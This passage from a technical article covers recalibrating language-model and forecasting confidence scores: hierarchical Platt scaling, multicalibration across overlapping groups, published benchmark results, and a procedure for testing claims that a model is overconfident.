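The system uses λ = 1. If the log loss is a sum over forecasts, a source with ten forecasts near 0.5 keeps about 56% of the offset estimated from its own data alone, and one with 100 keeps about 93%. If the log loss is an average, sources keep much less of it.

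The gains were small on the forecasting system's metric, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In preliminary tests with the language model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 0.72 points when the model had market prices and by 1.48 when it didn't. The hierarchical version raised it by 0.98 and 1.80 points, respectively. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither version clearly improved the index overall.

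Even the small gains may be overstated. Cross-validation left out one forecast at a time, so when a question appeared with several dates, its other forecasts stayed in the data used for the fit.

The offsets are meant to correct the overconfidence on Polymarket and underconfidence on DBnomics mentioned earlier. But an offset can correct overconfidence only if that means probabilities that are systematically too high. With a slope of 1, an offset of −0.5 lowers a forecast of 0.90 to 0.85, but it also lowers 0.10 to 0.06, which is more extreme. If forecasts were too extreme on one source and too cautious on another, each source would need its own slope.

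The DBnomics forecasts came from a simple statistical model that looks up similar past data, because the language model handled those data poorly. The contrast is therefore also between two forecasting models, not just two kinds of question.

### Multicalibration: groups that overlap

Separate maps and offsets assume that each question belongs to one group. But a question about drug doses is both medical and numerical, and separate maps for those groups might correct it in opposite directions. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to handle such overlaps. The paper addresses discrimination, such as a lender giving everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That probability can be right on average and still be unfair to the people who would repay.

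A predictor is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if, within every group, the average true probability among members with a prediction of *v* differs from *v* by at most α. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some predictions occur too rarely to check.

The repair loop works as follows:

1. Divide the probability scale into narrow intervals. Each combination of a group and an interval is a cell.
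2. In every cell with enough members, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to every prediction in that cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Check all the cells again, because the repair also changed the predictions of members who belong to other groups. Stop when every cell passes.

Here is the loop on 400 invented answers, all with 0.80 confidence, and two groups, medical and numerical:

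| Questions (100 of each) | Share right | Start | Repair numerical | Repair medical | Repair numerical again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and numerical | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medical only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Numerical only | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first repair lowers the confidence of all numerical answers to 65%, their joint accuracy. The medical answers among them are then still 5 points too high, and after those are corrected, the remaining numerical answers are too low. Both groups end up calibrated. The last row keeps its 10-point underconfidence because those questions are in neither group. The sign of a single repair can mislead, and only the net change shows the direction of the error. For example, the loop first lowers the purely numerical answers by 15 points and then raises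 them by 5, a net decrease of 10 points.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the loop must stop, because each repair brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount. Noise is a harder problem. Each repair determines which answers share a cell in the next round, so the data influence which comparisons the analyst makes, and error estimates for a fixed list of comparisons no longer apply. Taking a new sample for every repair would solve this but would require a lot of data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead give the loop access to the data through a noisy filter that returns a corrected value only when the current prediction is clearly wrong.

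Their bound on the number of labelled examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Halving the error tolerance α multiplies the bound by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8.

### When does it beat an ordinary map?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on nine datasets of tables, text and images. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, defined by features such as age, race or words in a comment. Their main measure was the calibration error in the worst group, using a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. These are some of the results, with the original repair loop in the last column:

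| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical spending survey | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic online comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Models that were already calibrated overall also tended to be calibrated within groups. On tabular data, Hansen and colleagues report no significant improvement for neural networks, although they describe a noticeable gain of 0.03 to 0.07 on a set of mortgage applications. On text and images, the repair loop improved the worst group in five of six cases, and isotonic regression did so in four. Isotonic regression uses no group information, so where it does as well as the repair loop, the model's error was probably similar across groups.

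Poorly calibrated classifiers such as naive Bayes improved more, but some of those gains are hard to interpret. On the medical spending survey, the repaired results were identical for all six types of classifier. This suggests that all the training data went to the repair under the chosen setting, so the original classifier made no difference.

The repair loop also needs data that could have been used for training. On the mortgage data, the setting that was best for the worst group lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Reusing the training data often increased the worst-group error, by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models on a credit dataset. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend first trying an ordinary recalibration method, such as isotonic regression, and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

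Later results mostly fit this advice. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports an image classifier with a worst-group ECE of 3.4 points. Multicalibration left it at 3.4 and temperature scaling raised it to 4.8, but results varied by about a point between training runs.

*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports a larger difference between methods for a model of census data. Isotonic regression lowered a measure of multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.406. But Platt scaling also made a measure of overall calibration about 11 times worse, which a well-fitted slope and intercept shouldn't do. The result probably reflects a failed or unsuitable fit and provides little evidence about group differences.

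### Groups of questions and answers

For a language model, the analyst also has to decide what counts as a group. *β-calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores for Generative QA* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) forms groups automatically. A small language model turns each question-answer pair into a list of 768 numbers, and a tree uses these numbers to divide the pairs repeatedly until each branch contains similar ones. β is the rule that assigns a pair to its branch, and β-calibration requires the stated confidence to be calibrated within every branch.

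These groups don't overlap, so histogram binning can correct each one separately. With 50 answers per bin and four bins per branch, a tree with 32 branches would need at least 6,400 labelled answers. For branches with too little data, a second version first fits a smooth map that shares information between branches, then applies the binning. Manggala and colleagues report that calibration within groups improved by about 10% to 40%.

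Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that a topic's average can still hide opposite errors. They studied Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For its computer security answers with corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers. The averages imply that the first group had about 34 answers, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, though this was a selected example.

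They then added groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model assigned the labels. These are the Brier scores on new answers:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One histogram map for all | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
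| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

A single recalibration map for all questions achieved between 65% and 86% of the total improvement. Grouping questions by topic added a real but smaller gain, and on three of the four sets, grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic. The best groups for finding errors may therefore differ from the subjects that users care about. Fedorova and colleagues tested only one model in this comparison, and they stress that the labelled answers must represent the questions the system will face.

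Local recalibration avoids fixed groups. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) replaces each confidence with a weighted accuracy among past cases in the same confidence bin, giving more weight to cases with similar features. The analyst sets a bandwidth that controls how quickly the weights fall as cases become less similar. A very large bandwidth turns the method into ordinary histogram binning, and a very small one makes each correction depend on a single outcome. The miscalibration field described earlier also averages errors over similar inputs, but its network learns which inputs to treat as similar.

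In one confidence bin of an image classifier, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.6 points, while the average local error was 4.1 points. Part of the gap between these two figures must be noise, because Luo and colleagues average absolute values, as ECE does, so random errors don't cancel out.

### Testing a verdict

These methods suggest a procedure for checking a claim that a model is overconfident.

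1. **Fix the claim and the groups beforehand.** State what the probability refers to and whether "overconfident" means a positive mean gap, over-extremity or over-prediction. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, which means they recorded their plan in advance. Define groups by features known before anyone marks the answers, since Hansen and colleagues note that one can nearly always make an imperfect model fail by grouping its mistakes. Set a minimum group size too.
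2. **Report signed measures for each group.** Give the mean gap, the slope and the intercept with intervals, and also the intercept with the slope held at 1. Resample whole questions or events, so that repeated forecasts don't count as independent evidence. With 20 calibrated groups, about one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance, so widen the intervals accordingly.
3. **Fit several families with cross-fitting.** Compare temperature, Platt, beta and isotonic maps, fitted to all groups together, to each group and with partial pooling. Keep every forecast on the same question in the same fold. Check which way each map moves the probabilities the model actually uses, and whether it improves the score on the fold left out.
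4. **Hold out whole groups.** Fit the maps on the other groups and test them on the one left out, since random folds don't test transfer.
5. **Allow for an undecided result.** Give a direction only if the interval for the chosen measure excludes the neutral value (0 for a gap or intercept, 1 for a slope) and the cross-fitted families agree on which way to move the probabilities. Undecided doesn't mean calibrated.

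In the three-subject example from the start of the section, the model stated only one level of confidence, 0.80, so the data can't determine a slope, and any claim has to be about the mean gap. With three groups, 98.3% intervals keep the chance of any false direction near 5%. History's interval then runs from about +1 to +9 points, which supports overconfidence. Chemistry's runs from about −1 to +23, so its direction is undecided even though its gap is larger. Law is also undecided, because a calibrated model would get at least 15 of 16 answers right about 14% of the time, and the separate and partially pooled maps move 0.80 in opposite directions.
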